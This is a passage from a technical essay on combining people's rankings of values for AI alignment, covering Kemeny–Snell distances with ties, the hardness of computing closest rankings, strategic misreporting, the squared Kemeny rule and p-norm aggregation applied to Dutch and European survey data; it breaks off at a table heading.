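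The right penalty also depends on what respondents mean by a tie. If they judge two values equally important, p = ½ fits well, since equality is midway between the two opposite judgments. If the tie only reflects a missing answer, the pair is left out of that person's count, so no penalty applies. Romano and colleagues describe this option for people who name their three most trusted news sources out of seven. These people's answers rank each chosen source above the other four but don't show how those four compare, just as Kohn's procedure left the middle qualities uncompared.

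Distances are harder to define for the answer "I can't compare them." Rabinowicz suggests extending the count of ordered pairs to incomplete rankings. A respondent who can't compare safety and honesty asserts neither ordered pair, so the answer is 1 away from each strict order and 2 away from a tie. Rast, in *Perspectival Disagreement*, describes an older measure, published by Bogart in 1973, that scores incomparable and tied items alike, so the distance between those two answers is 0. A survey that records the two answers separately should use Rabinowicz's method.

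### Comparisons that depend on one another

Suppose Dana puts safety first and ties honesty and privacy, while Eli ties all three. The Kemeny–Snell distance between their rankings is 2, with 1 for safety against honesty and 1 for safety against privacy. But because both rank honesty and privacy equally, if they disagree about safety and honesty, they must also disagree about safety and privacy.

Duddy and Piggins call this double counting. In their simplest example, two people accept a claim p and disagree about q, so they must also disagree about "p and q". Counting disagreements gives a distance of 2, but intuitively it should be 1. *Measuring Dissimilarity between Judgment Sets* likewise limits simple counting to logically independent items. Comparisons within a ranking are never fully independent, because rankings are transitive. Duddy and Piggins's own measure puts Dana and Eli one step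 apart.

Whether the second disagreement should count depends on how the result will be used. If an AI system will consult the ranking whenever two values conflict, counting both disagreements is reasonable, because Dana and Eli disagree about how the system should handle two kinds of conflict. Counting steps can instead understate a disagreement, since raising safety above eleven tied values is a single step, just as raising it above one is. A researcher who thinks Dana and Eli differ only in how much safety matters can count steps, or compute the result both ways and report any value whose place changes.

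### Longer sequences and top places

The Kemeny–Snell distance also ignores agreement about three or more items at once. Gustaf Arrhenius and Erik Carlson independently constructed examples of this, and Rabinowicz reports one. With fairness (F) as a fourth value, it compares these rankings:

| | Order | Distance from the first | Sets of three in the same order as in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | S, H, P, F | – | – |
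| Second | H, P, F, S | 6 | H, P, F |
| Third | H, F, S, P | 6 | none |
| Fourth | H, S, F, P | 4 | none |

The second and third rankings are both 6 away from the first, although the second only moves safety to the bottom and the third keeps no three values in the same order. Arrhenius suggested also counting triples and longer sequences, but it is unclear how to weigh these against pairs. The fourth ranking agrees with the first on more pairs than the second does but shares no triple with the first, and the proposal doesn't determine whether the second or the fourth is closer to the first.

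Two measures look beyond pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard, 2019) counts disagreements about which item comes top in larger subsets. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) compares the choices that two rankings would lead to from every subset. Neither helps with this example if subsets of the same size count equally, because the second and third rankings each disagree with the first about the top item in three pairs, three triples and the full set of four. It is simpler to keep the Kemeny–Snell distance and use shared sequences to choose between equally close rankings.

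These measures are more useful for addressing a separate complaint, that the top of a ranking matters more than the bottom. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, give the example of a list of the world's ten best cities to live in. Without weights, swapping Melbourne and Vienna, ranked first and second, changes the distance as much as swapping Toronto and Calgary, ranked fourth and fifth. They propose giving more weight to swaps near the top. They also allow less weight for swaps between similar items, which could suit a survey that lists both "personal security" and "public security".

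Rast multiplies each difference in position by a weight that falls from the top of the list to the bottom. With four items, swapping the top two then gives a distance of 7 and swapping the bottom two gives 3, while the unweighted measure gives 2 for both. However, the weights come from only one of the two rankings being compared, so the distance from John's ranking to Mary's can be 11 while the reverse distance is 13. Someone combining survey answers would have to decide whether the weights should follow the respondents' rankings or the proposed combined ranking. Weighting makes sense if an AI system will act mainly on the top few values. If any two values might conflict, it is an advantage to treat all positions equally, as Kemeny and Snell's axioms require.

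### Whether similarities add up

*It Simply Does Not Add Up* (Morreau 2010) raises a deeper doubt about whether things can be more or less similar overall. Its example comes from John Maynard Keynes. A book bound in blue morocco leather is somewhat like one in red morocco. Rebinding it in blue calf makes it less similar, and dyeing the calf red makes it more similar again, but colour and leather have no rate of exchange, so we can't say whether the gain makes up for the loss.

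Morreau then applies Arrow's theorem to the problem, with respects of similarity in place of voters. If overall similarity depends only on similarities in several respects, one respect must be a dictator. This is awkward for Kemeny, who looked for the most similar ranking in order to get around Arrow's theorem.

Distance is easier to measure between rankings than between books, though. Morreau accepts that dimensions can trade off when they share a scale, as distances north and east do. Disagreements about pairs of values share a scale if reversing safety and honesty is as large a difference as reversing honesty and privacy. Neutrality assumes this, and a survey designer can decide whether to accept it. But no similar unit relates disagreements about pairs to differences in position or in longer sequences, so there may be no fact about whether Kemeny and Snell's measure of similarity or Cook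 and Seiford's is correct.

Morreau also allows that people may sometimes set the rates of exchange as they like. Car enthusiasts, for instance, could decide how many original parts a rebuilt sports car needs to count as the one James Dean wrecked. Choosing a distance measure for a survey is this kind of decision. The researcher should fix the measure, and the reason for it, before seeing the answers, so that nobody can pick the one that gives a favoured result. The researcher should then check whether another measure would change the ordering.

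The choice of measure may often not matter. Duchin and Tapp applied a pairwise and a positional measure to more than 1,000 Scottish local elections and found that both often gave identical centres for the groups of voters they identified. But those voters could tie candidates only by leaving them off the ballot, so the finding is weaker evidence about surveys in which people tie values on purpose.

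## Computing the ordering closest to all the answers

Once a researcher has chosen a distance, the Kemeny rule turns the answers into a result. If n respondents gave the rankings R1, R2, …, Rn, and d is the Kemeny–Snell distance, each possible result R has the total

total(R) = d(R1, R) + d(R2, R) + … + d(Rn, R)

The rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the surveyed rankings. Minimising the average distance selects the same ranking, but minimising the sum of squared distances or the largest distance may select a different one.

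### A ten-person example

Suppose ten people rank safety (S), honesty (H) and privacy (P). Three put S first, H second and P third. Five tie S and H and put P below them. The other two put P first and tie S and H below it.

The distance between two rankings is a sum over pairs of items, so an ordering's total distance from all the answers is too. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) gives the amount each pair contributes. Placing a above b adds 2 to the total for every respondent who ranks b higher and 1 for every respondent who ties them. Tying a and b adds 1 for every respondent who ranks one above the other.

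| Pair | Answers | Cost of placing the first above | Cost of a tie | Cost of placing the second above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and H | 3 for S, 7 ties, 0 for H | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| S and P | 8 for S, 0 ties, 2 for P | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| H and P | 8 for H, 0 ties, 2 for P | 4 | 10 | 16 |

The total distance from the answers is therefore 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 for "S and H tied, P last" and 7 + 4 + 4 = 15 for "S, H, P". Counting person by person gives the same totals. The tied ranking is 1 away from each of the first three people, 0 from each of the next five and 4 from each of the last two (3 + 0 + 8 = 11). The strict ranking is 0, 1 and 5 away from the people in those three groups (0 + 5 + 10 = 15).

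For every pair, the tied ranking uses the option that adds the least distance, so no other ranking can be closer to the answers, and the remaining eleven don't need to be checked. It ties safety and honesty although nobody ranks honesty higher, which is the breach of unanimity described earlier.

The same calculation can be done by taking a majority vote on each ordered pair. Including a pair in the result adds 1 to the total distance for each respondent whose ranking lacks it, and leaving it out adds 1 for each respondent whose ranking contains it. All ten respondents place safety at least as high as honesty, and seven place honesty at least as high as safety. Majorities favour including both pairs, which makes safety and honesty tied.

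### Searching for the closest ranking

The cheapest options don't always fit together. When they form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, one has to compare whole rankings.

The number of values affects the work of this search far more than the number of respondents does. Romano and colleagues point out that once a program has counted the answers for each pair, the work of comparing rankings depends only on the number of items. For example, the 1,376 answers to the Dutch energy survey reduce to three counts for each of the ten pairs of values.

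| Values | Strict rankings | All rankings, including those with ties | Steps in dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 211 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 102,247,563 | 58,025 |
| 18 | about 6.4 quadrillion | about 3.4 quintillion | about 387 million |

Exhaustive search computes the total for every possible ranking. At a million rankings a second, this would take about four seconds for ten values and about 200 years for eighteen, the length of each list in Rokeach's survey.

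Dynamic programming solves the problem for small sets of values and reuses the answers. It works because the cost of putting privacy below both safety and honesty is 8 however those two are arranged. The program finds the best ranking of every set of two values, then of every set of three, and so on. For each set, it tries every possible bottom level and adds up three costs:

- the cost of the best ranking of the remaining values, which it has already found;
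- the cost of tying the values in the bottom level with one another;
- the cost of placing the remaining values above them.

In the ten-person example, the best ordering of safety and honesty has 3 disagreements with people's answers, and putting privacy below them adds 8, for a total of 11. An ordinary computer can handle the 387 million steps needed for eighteen values, but thirty values would need about 206 trillion.

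Integer programming instead describes a ranking with yes-or-no variables and hands the search to a general-purpose solver. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) uses a formulation that allows ties. The variable x(r, s) is 1 if item r ranks at least as high as item s, and 0 otherwise. Two kinds of constraint make sure that the variables describe a ranking:

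- x(r, s) + x(s, r) ≥ 1, so that at least one of any two items ranks at least as high as the other. If both variables are 1, the items tie.
- x(r, s) + x(s, t) ≤ 1 + x(r, t), so that the ranking is transitive. If r ranks at least as high as s, and s at least as high as t, the left side is 2, which forces x(r, t) to be 1.

Changing the first constraint from "≥ 1" to "= 1" rules out ties. Eighteen values need 306 variables and 4,896 transitivity constraints. The solver can discard a whole group of rankings once it has shown that none of them beats the best ranking found so far, so it doesn't check every ranking.

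Sometimes the problem splits into smaller ones. Kawashima and Sukegawa draw an arrow from a to b if placing a above b adds less to the total distance from the answers than placing b above a or tying them. They draw arrows both ways if a tie adds the least, or if two of the three options share the smallest addition. Items that can reach one another along the arrows form a group. If an arrow runs from an item in one group to an item in another, every closest ranking places the first item above the second. In the ten-person example, safety and honesty form a group and arrows run from both to privacy, so every closest ranking places privacy below both.

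They also prove that if, for every pair in a group, a tie adds no more to the total distance from the answers than either order would, then some closest ranking ties the whole group. Every closest ranking ties any pair in that group for which a tie adds strictly less distance than either order, as with safety and honesty here.

The program also needs a rule for values that a respondent left unranked. If a respondent's list includes neither fairness nor transparency, the program can treat the two as tied or leave the pair out of that person's count. Romano and colleagues show that the choice makes no difference if the final ordering must be strict, with no ties. If ties are allowed, treating such pairs as tied pushes rarely ranked values towards a tie, whatever people think of them.

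### When the computation is hard

In 1989, Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding the closest strict ranking is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items.

The problem is easy for two strict rankings, because each of them is a closest ranking, but it is hard for three or more respondents. In 2001, Dwork and colleagues showed that it is hard for four respondents and for every larger even number, and asked whether it is also hard for three. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved that it is, which implies the same for every larger number. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, found the proof in July 2026, and Peters simplified it with further help from AI.

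The proof treats the problem as removing cycles from a network. Each majority preference between two values is an arrow, weighted by the size of the majority. The closest strict ranking is the one that minimizes the total weight of the arrows it reverses. Peters constructs three rankings whose cycles encode the problem of dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts, which was already known to be hard. Allowing ties in the result doesn't make the problem easier, because when all the answers are strict, some strict ranking is always among the closest.

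Checking whether a proposed ordering is the closest is also hard. A single closer ordering proves that it isn't, but there is probably no comparably short proof, in general, that it is. According to *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026), checking also becomes hard at three rankings.

These results describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of items, so they matter little for a list of five to eighteen values but would matter for ranking hundreds of policies. Romano and colleagues report that exact methods still require a lot of computation for a few hundred items, especially when respondents disagree.

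For such cases they offer BOLT, a faster method that doesn't guarantee the closest ranking. BOLT starts from several plausible rankings and moves one item at a time, either to a level of its own or into an existing level, whenever the move lowers the total distance from the answers. For a given order of the items, it can also find the best way to divide them into levels. Most methods of this kind involve chance and can give different results on different runs, but BOLT always gives the same result. Adding up the smallest possible distance for each pair of items provides a partial check. A ranking whose total equals this sum, as the tied ranking's does in the ten-person example, is certainly closest. If the total is higher, the difference is the most by which the ranking could be improved.

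BOLT can also search for results of a required form, such as a fixed number of levels or a list of the top three items. With ten values and exactly five levels, there are about 5.1 million possible rankings instead of 102 million.

### Several equally close rankings

If five of ten people rank safety above honesty and the other five tie them, both "safety above honesty" and a tie have a total distance of 5 from the answers. A four-item example from Kawashima and Sukegawa has two closest rankings; one pair of items is tied in both, and another pair is tied in only one. A solver usually stops after finding one closest ranking. To find the rest, a researcher can exclude each ranking found and search again until the total distance rises.

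Reporting all the closest rankings is the most informative option because it shows a developer which conflicts the survey settles. If every closest ranking puts safety above privacy, the developer can rely on that order even if honesty's position varies among them.

Another option is to keep only what the closest rankings share and withhold judgment on the rest. Rabinowicz points out that the shared part may not itself be closest. In Condorcet's cycle, the three closest rankings have no ordered pair in common, so their shared part ranks nothing. Its distance from each group's ranking is 3, whereas each of the closest rankings is an average of 8/3 away from the groups' rankings.

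Keeping only the shared part can also settle a question the researcher meant to leave open. In the example with five people on each side, one closest ranking puts safety above honesty and the other ties them. Both contain the ordered pair (safety, honesty), but only the tie contains (honesty, safety). The shared part is therefore (safety, honesty) alone, which means that safety ranks above honesty.

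Rabinowicz suggests that treating the whole set of closest rankings as the group's position may be more reasonable. If a set's distance from a respondent's ranking is the average of its members' distances, the set is as close to the answers overall as each member is. The set also preserves more information than the part its members share, because different sets can have the same shared part.

If an AI system needs a single ordering, somebody has to pick one. Franch, Zardini and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus ranking by quantum annealing*, see this choice as an advantage because users can apply criteria that are hard to put into a formula. In a survey of values, that would let the person running it decide a question the respondents left open, so a rule announced in advance, such as a random draw, is safer.

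### How a third value changes the order of two others

Rabinowicz reproduces two profiles that Kemeny used to show that the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In both, two people rank safety above honesty and one ranks honesty above safety.

| | Two people | One person | Closest by sum of distances | Closest by sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | S, P, H | H, S, P | S, P, H | S, then H and P tied |
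| Profile B | S, H, P | H, P, S | S, H, P | S and H tied, then P |

The results that Rabinowicz lists, in which safety above honesty becomes a tie, are those in the last column. They come from squaring the distances, a variant that Kemeny also mentioned. Under the Kemeny rule itself, safety ranks above honesty in both profiles, so a different example is needed. This one has seven people:

| | Original answers | Answers with privacy moved to the bottom |
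|---|---|---|
| Two people | S, H, P | S, H, P |
| Two people | P, S, H | S, H, P |
| Three people | H, P, S | H, S, P |
| Closest ranking | H, P, S | S, H, P |

Four of the seven rank safety above honesty in both columns. In the original answers, majorities of five to two also favour honesty over privacy and privacy over safety, which completes a cycle. The ordering that disagrees least with the answers overrules the narrowest majority, so it puts honesty above safety. When everyone puts privacy last, there is no cycle, and the closest ordering keeps safety above honesty.

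Kawashima and Sukegawa's results imply that a third value can do this only if the arrows put the two values in the same group. Drawing the arrows therefore shows which parts of the result depend only on direct comparisons.

A third value can also create or remove a tie. Take ten people with these answers:

- Two answer S, P, H.
- Two answer S, H, P.
- Three tie S and H and put P below them.
- Three put P first and tie S and H below it.

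The closest ranking ties safety and honesty and puts privacy last, with a total of 20. If one of the two people who answered S, H, P switches to S, P, H, its total rises to 22, and S, P, H becomes the closest ranking, with a total of 20. The result now ranks safety above honesty because one person moved honesty below privacy, even though nobody changed their mind about how safety compares with honesty.

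### Gaining by misreporting

A respondent who cares mainly that safety should outrank honesty could make that last switch on purpose. Whether they would gain overall depends on what else they want, since their true ranking, S, H, P, is 1 away from the tied result and 2 away from the new one.

In *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) assume that people want the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking. They call a method strategy-proof if nobody can bring the result closer to their true ranking by submitting a different one. They study only strict rankings, for which the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof with up to three items, given a suitable way of choosing between equally close results, but not with four or more.

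Adding fairness (F) as a fourth value makes it possible to gain in this sense. Suppose that seven people answer as follows:

- Two answer F, S, H, P.
- Two answer H, P, F, S.
- The other three answer S, H, P, F; S, P, F, H; and P, F, S, H.

The closest ranking is F, S, H, P. If one of the people whose true ranking is H, P, F, S reports P, F, S, H instead, the reported ranking becomes the closest. The distance from this person's true ranking to the result falls from 8 to 6. The result now matches their true view that privacy ranks above fairness and safety, but no longer matches their view that honesty ranks above privacy. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) cites a proof that, under the Kemeny rule, no one can gain by misreporting without some loss of this kind.

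In this example honesty, the person's top value, falls from third place to last, so they probably would not be pleased. Athanasoglou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using an example from Nishimura and Ok in which a professor ranks three job candidates in the order A, B, C. The rankings B, A, C and A, C, B are equally far from the professor's own. But A, C, B gives the professor a better outcome in more cases if the department will hire the highest-ranked candidate who turns out to be available. The same could be true of an AI system that acts mainly on the highest-ranked value relevant to a decision.

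Replacing the Kemeny rule wouldn't solve the problem. Eberl and Lederer prove that with at least five items and an even number of respondents, no method that treats all respondents alike and satisfies Weak Pareto is strategy-proof. With four items, the same holds if the number of respondents is a multiple of four. They found the core of the proof by computer and verified it with the proof checker Isabelle. The result doesn't cover odd numbers of respondents, and methods that meet all three conditions exist for four items with three or five respondents. Athanasoglou and colleagues found strategy-proof methods for any number of items, but these give one person far more influence than the rest, which defeats the purpose of a survey.

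Eberl and Lederer measure how much a respondent can gain by lying, counting the pairs of items on which the respondent's true ranking agrees with the result. Ten items make 45 pairs. In the worst cases under the Kemeny rule, someone who would agree with the result on only one pair after answering honestly can raise this to at least 35 by lying. These cases are constructed with as many other voters as necessary. To exploit one, a respondent would have to know roughly how everyone else had answered and work out a false ranking that helps. That is unlikely in a large survey that keeps its answers private until it closes, though an organised group could have more success.

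A researcher can calculate at least how many people would have to lie or misread the question to reverse a result. By the triangle inequality, one person's answer can change the gap between the totals of two rankings by at most twice the distance between them. In the first ten-person example, "S and H tied, P last" beats "S, H, P" by 4, and the two rankings are 1 apart, so each person can change the gap by at most 2. It would therefore take at least three people to reverse the order of the totals.

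Designers can bias the result even if respondents answer honestly. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) looks for weak points in proposals to give AI systems the combined values of society. It groups manipulations by whether they affect whose values count, how those values are measured or how they are combined. Designers could include only people likely to agree with them, ask loaded questions or restrict the possible answers. They could also work out which ethically defensible method gives the result they want and adopt it. With the Kemeny rule, they could choose the distance measure or the code for missing answers that suits them, or pick their preferred ranking when several are equally close.

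Baum doesn't consider all such influence bad. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and open argument is part of a healthy democracy. But someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and Baum argues that the combined values can't be the standard for that decision, because they depend on it.

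## Deciding how much distant minorities count

Under the Kemeny rule, if more than half of the respondents give the same ranking, that ranking wins, however far it is from everyone else's. A researcher who wants smaller groups to affect the result can keep the same distance measure but minimise the sum of the squared distances, which gives long distances more weight, or minimise the largest distance, which makes the result depend only on the respondents farthest from it.

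### A polarised example

Suppose seven of ten people rank safety (S) first, honesty (H) second and privacy (P) third, and the other three rank them in reverse. The Kemeny–Snell distance between the two rankings is 6.

| Result | Distance from each of the seven | Distance from each of the three | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, P | 0 | 6 | 18 | 108 | 6 |
| S, then H and P tied | 1 | 5 | 22 | 82 | 5 |
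| S, P, H | 2 | 4 | 26 | 76 | 4 |
| All tied | 3 | 3 | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| P, H, S | 6 | 0 | 42 | 252 | 6 |

The majority's own ranking has the smallest sum of distances. The sum of squared distances is smallest for S, P, H, which agrees with the minority on honesty against privacy and with the majority on the other two pairs. H, S, P does equally well because it also agrees with the minority on just one pair, so the rule doesn't determine which pair follows the minority's order. A tie among all three values gives the smallest maximum distance, as do the two rankings that tie safety and privacy and place honesty either above or below them.

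If only one of the ten had dissented, the sum of squares would still have moved the result one step from the majority's ranking, for example to S first with H and P tied. A lone dissenter has this effect against as many as ten opponents but not against twelve. The largest distance doesn't depend on how many people hold each ranking, so one person against a million would be enough to tie all three values, even if that person had reversed the answer scale by mistake.

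### The squared Kemeny rule

Kemeny proposed both the sum of distances and the sum of squared distances in 1959, but later researchers worked almost entirely on the unsquared sum. In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) argue for the squared version. They work with strict rankings and define distance as the number of pairs that two rankings order differently.

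Their main example is a booking site whose user wants hotels sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. The Kemeny rule returns the price ranking and ignores reviews and location, while the squared rule mixes all three. For six hotels in New Haven, the price and review rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With weights of 70% on price and 30% on reviews, the squared rule matched the price ranking on seven of these pairs and the review ranking on three.

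This proportional split holds for any two rankings, up to rounding. If the rankings are d apart and the result lies between them at a distance x from the first, it is d − x from the second. If the first ranking has weight w, the result minimises w·x² + (1 − w)·(d − x)², which gives x = (1 − w)·d. In the polarised example, this is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The nearest whole number is 2, which is the distance of S, P, H from the majority's ranking.

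Lederer and colleagues prove that the squared rule is the only one that satisfies this proportionality and three more general conditions. The rule must treat all items alike, a sufficiently large group must be able to determine the outcome, and a result that two groups of respondents each reach separately must also be a result for the two groups together. A 1978 theorem singles out the Kemeny rule in a similar way, with a majority condition in place of proportionality. So the choice between the two rules largely depends on whether majorities should decide or groups should have influence in proportion to their size.

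With more than two rankings, minorities get a weaker guarantee. Let D be the largest possible distance between rankings, and suppose a share α of respondents hold the same ranking. Choosing that ranking would give an average squared distance of at most (1 − α)·D². If the winner is at a distance d from it, the winner's average is at least α·d². The winner has the lowest average, so α·d² ≤ (1 − α)·D², and d is at most √((1 − α)/α) times D. For a group of 80%, this limit is half of D, but for a group of 50% or less it is at least D and so guarantees nothing.

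Exact calculations for six items show that the squared rule can return the complete reverse of a ranking held by about 17% of respondents. For large numbers of items, another theorem rules this out for any group above 25%. The Kemeny rule can return the complete reverse of the ranking held by any group below 50%.

The two rules can produce very different rankings even when no group has a majority. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities by income, air quality and sunshine, weighted 40%, 30% and 30%. The Kemeny rule put the seven richest cities at the top, in order of income. Under the squared rule, Rome, Dubai and three other cities each rose six places, while Paris fell nine.

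The squared rule has two practical drawbacks. It fails a weak form of strategy-proofness that the Kemeny rule satisfies. It also depends on each person's total distance, so a program has to keep every distinct ranking instead of reducing the survey to counts for each pair of values. The problem is still manageable for a list of values. In tests with three to five distinct rankings, a general-purpose solver handled up to 80 items reasonably well. Minimising the largest distance is also NP-hard in general. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* describes this as looking for a centre, a ranking within a given distance of every respondent's.

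### A formula with an adjustable exponent

In AI research, the best-known method for combining value rankings covers a whole range of such choices with one number, p. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, introduced it for numerical comparisons of values, and Lera-Leri and colleagues extended it to rankings in 2024. For rankings, it has four steps:

1. Record the position of each value in each person's ranking, giving tied values the same position.
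2. Choose an exponent p, which can be any number from 1 upwards, and a weight for each person.
3. Find the combined position of each value that minimises the formula below. The position can be a fraction, such as 2.5.
4. Rank one value above another if their combined positions differ by more than 0.05, and otherwise tie them.

If Ri(j) is the position that person i gives value j, wi is that person's weight and R(j) is the combined position, the quantity to minimise is

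U = [ Σi Σj wi · |Ri(j) − R(j)|^p ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, every gap counts in proportion to its size, and the best combined position is the median. With p = 2, the gaps are squared, and the best position is the mean. As p grows, the largest gaps dominate. At p = ∞, only the largest gap counts, and the best position is the midpoint between the highest and lowest positions. If five people put privacy in positions 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, its combined position is 1 with p = 1, 2 with p = 2, and 3 with p = ∞.

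The researchers solve the problem as a regression. Each answer becomes an equation, such as "the combined position of privacy is 5". Because the equations contradict one another, the researchers find the positions that come closest to satisfying them all by minimising the p-norm of Ax − b, where x holds the unknown positions, b lists everyone's answers and A is a stack of identity matrices, one per person. Each person's rows are multiplied by wi^(1/p). Linear programming solves p = 1 and p = ∞, and a weighted average solves p = 2. For other exponents, an algorithm solves a series of weighted p = 2 problems until the answer converges.

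Each equation contains only one unknown, so the combined position of privacy depends only on where people put privacy. This makes the method far easier to compute than the Kemeny rule. It also means the exponent applies to the gap on a single value, not to a person's total distance. With p = 2 the method therefore differs from the squared Kemeny rule, and with p = ∞ it minimises the largest gap on any one value, even if the person with that gap is not the farthest away overall. Abia Alonso and colleagues give a more general formula that applies p to each person's whole distance. With the Kemeny–Snell distance, setting p to 1, 2 and ∞ in this formula gives the three winners in the polarised example.

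### Five values in a Dutch municipality

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to the Dutch energy survey. They had used 795 residents' choices and written reasons to estimate how each resident ranked five values, and they gave every resident the same weight. The table shows the combined positions, where 1 is the top.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
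|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie at the top because they have the same median, although their means differ by 0.39. Two values can have the same median even when some people rank one higher and nobody ranks it lower, but their means will then differ. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness comes first, nature second, and the other three values tie. At p = ∞, all five tie.

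The last result contains very little information about these residents. The midpoint is 3 whenever at least one person ranks a value first and at least one ranks it last, and in a survey of several hundred people this will probably happen to every value. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap from 3 positions to 2, but it raised the average gap by 8% and produced an ordering that settles no conflict between values.

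The researchers also combined the residents' matrices of values and policies. At p = 1 the combined matrix was all zeros, because no value was relevant to any policy for more than half of the residents. At p = ∞ every entry was 0.5. Only p = 2 gave an informative matrix, in which each entry was the share of residents who had a 1 in that position. For example, 45.2% of residents linked leadership to the policy that the municipality should take the lead.

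### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second application treated each of the 34 countries in the European Values Study data as one respondent and scored it by the share of its people who called religion important. If the combined figure is above 0.5, religiosity ranks first.

| p | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
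| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With equal weights, religiosity leads at every exponent, but its lead at p = 1 depends on which of many equally good values the computation returned. In the figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues published in 2022, 17 of the 34 countries fall below 0.5 and 17 above. The closest on either side are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Any number between those two minimises the sum of the gaps, so the computation could equally have returned 0.49, which would have put permissiveness first.

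With population weights, large countries such as Germany, France and Britain pull the result towards permissiveness, which ranks first at p = 1 and, narrowly, at p = 2. Religiosity ranks first at p = 3, only because the exponent changes, since the survey answers are the same in all three rows.

At p = ∞ the weights drop out of the formula, and the result for a population of about 687 million is the midpoint between the figures for just two countries, Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94). Minorities within a country have no comparable influence. The fifth of Poles who didn't call religion important count only through Poland's overall figure of 0.80.

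Minimising only the largest gap (p = ∞) can also leave part of the answer undetermined. The researchers combined national judgements of divorce and of homosexual couples as parents, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among non-religious people, the largest gap concerned homosexual couples, on whom judgements ranged from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. Any figure for divorce is equally good as long as its own gaps are smaller than that one. The researchers reported 0.234 for divorce in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024, and both figures meet this condition.

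### Choosing the exponent

The same p can have different effects in different surveys. Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated the value of p at which the result is equally far from the results for p = 1 and p = ∞. It was about 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. They advise decision-makers to plot these distances before choosing p. Like the distance measure, p is safer to choose before seeing the full results, for example by plotting the distances for a pilot sample.

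Abia Alonso and colleagues match the exponent p to the decision. They recommend p = 1 for a city budget when many residents have taken part and the participants represent the population. They suggest p = ∞ for decisions that need special care for a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and a value in between when poorer residents are under-represented, to correct the bias in turnout.

Only the first of these recommendations is convincing. A higher exponent increases the influence of unusual answers, whoever gives them. It would therefore do a lot for a rich resident with eccentric views but nothing for poorer residents whose rankings resemble everyone else's. The weights in the formula are a more direct remedy, since a researcher can give more weight to people from groups that answered less often, but they have no effect at p = ∞. Similarly, for the ramps, people with restricted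 mobility benefit from p = ∞ only if their rankings are the most extreme.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, based the exponent on respondents' own views. They used the European Social Survey, in which people say whether a fair society should have only small differences in living standards. They counted agreement as support for a high exponent and disagreement as support for a low one, and arrived at p = 2.5. They then assigned each country's vote to the result closest to its own values. The result for p = 2.5 received ten votes, p = 2.2 seven, p = 1 four, and p = 10 one. A method that uses several exponents at once also received one.

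These results differed very little, with the combined preference for tradition over pleasure between 0.35 and 0.37 in all of them. The researchers also replaced the answers about fairness with eight invented sets. In seven of these, the most votes went to p = 2.2, which doesn't depend on people's views on fairness. The question also doesn't match its use, since someone who wants incomes to be more equal hasn't said that the most unusual opinions should have more influence.

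Abia Alonso and colleagues also object that, whatever the exponent, an ordering can be close to people's own orderings and still lead to decisions that few of them would make. They propose measuring the distance between two sets of values by how much the resulting decisions differ, a principle they call Minimal Decision Divergence. In participatory budgeting, the best combined ordering would be the one whose list of funded projects is as similar as possible to the lists that individual residents' orderings would produce.

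This measure would not count the reversal of two values that never conflict in the decisions at hand, whereas the Kemeny–Snell distance counts every reversal equally. That is an advantage if the ordering has a single known use, but an AI system that encounters new kinds of conflict could apply an order that nobody had checked. The proposal is still a plan, and Abia Alonso and colleagues expect such tailored methods to need more data and computing power than general ones.

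### Several orderings for several groups

In the polarised example, no respondent gave either compromise result, the ranking S, P, H or the three-way tie. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let the population divide. Each person starts with their own weights for the values and sets a limit on how much other people's weights may differ from theirs. The algorithm links people who are within each other's limits and moves them step by step towards their neighbours, while their original views pull them back. It cuts the link between two people if they move too far apart. Those who stay linked converge on an agreement.

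They tested this on 876 residents from the Dutch survey and on 36 countries from the European Values Study, with limits based on the distances between respondents. Tighter limits produced more groups. The table shows the average distance between the weights of people or countries in the same group.

| | Number of groups | Average distance within groups |
|---|---|---|
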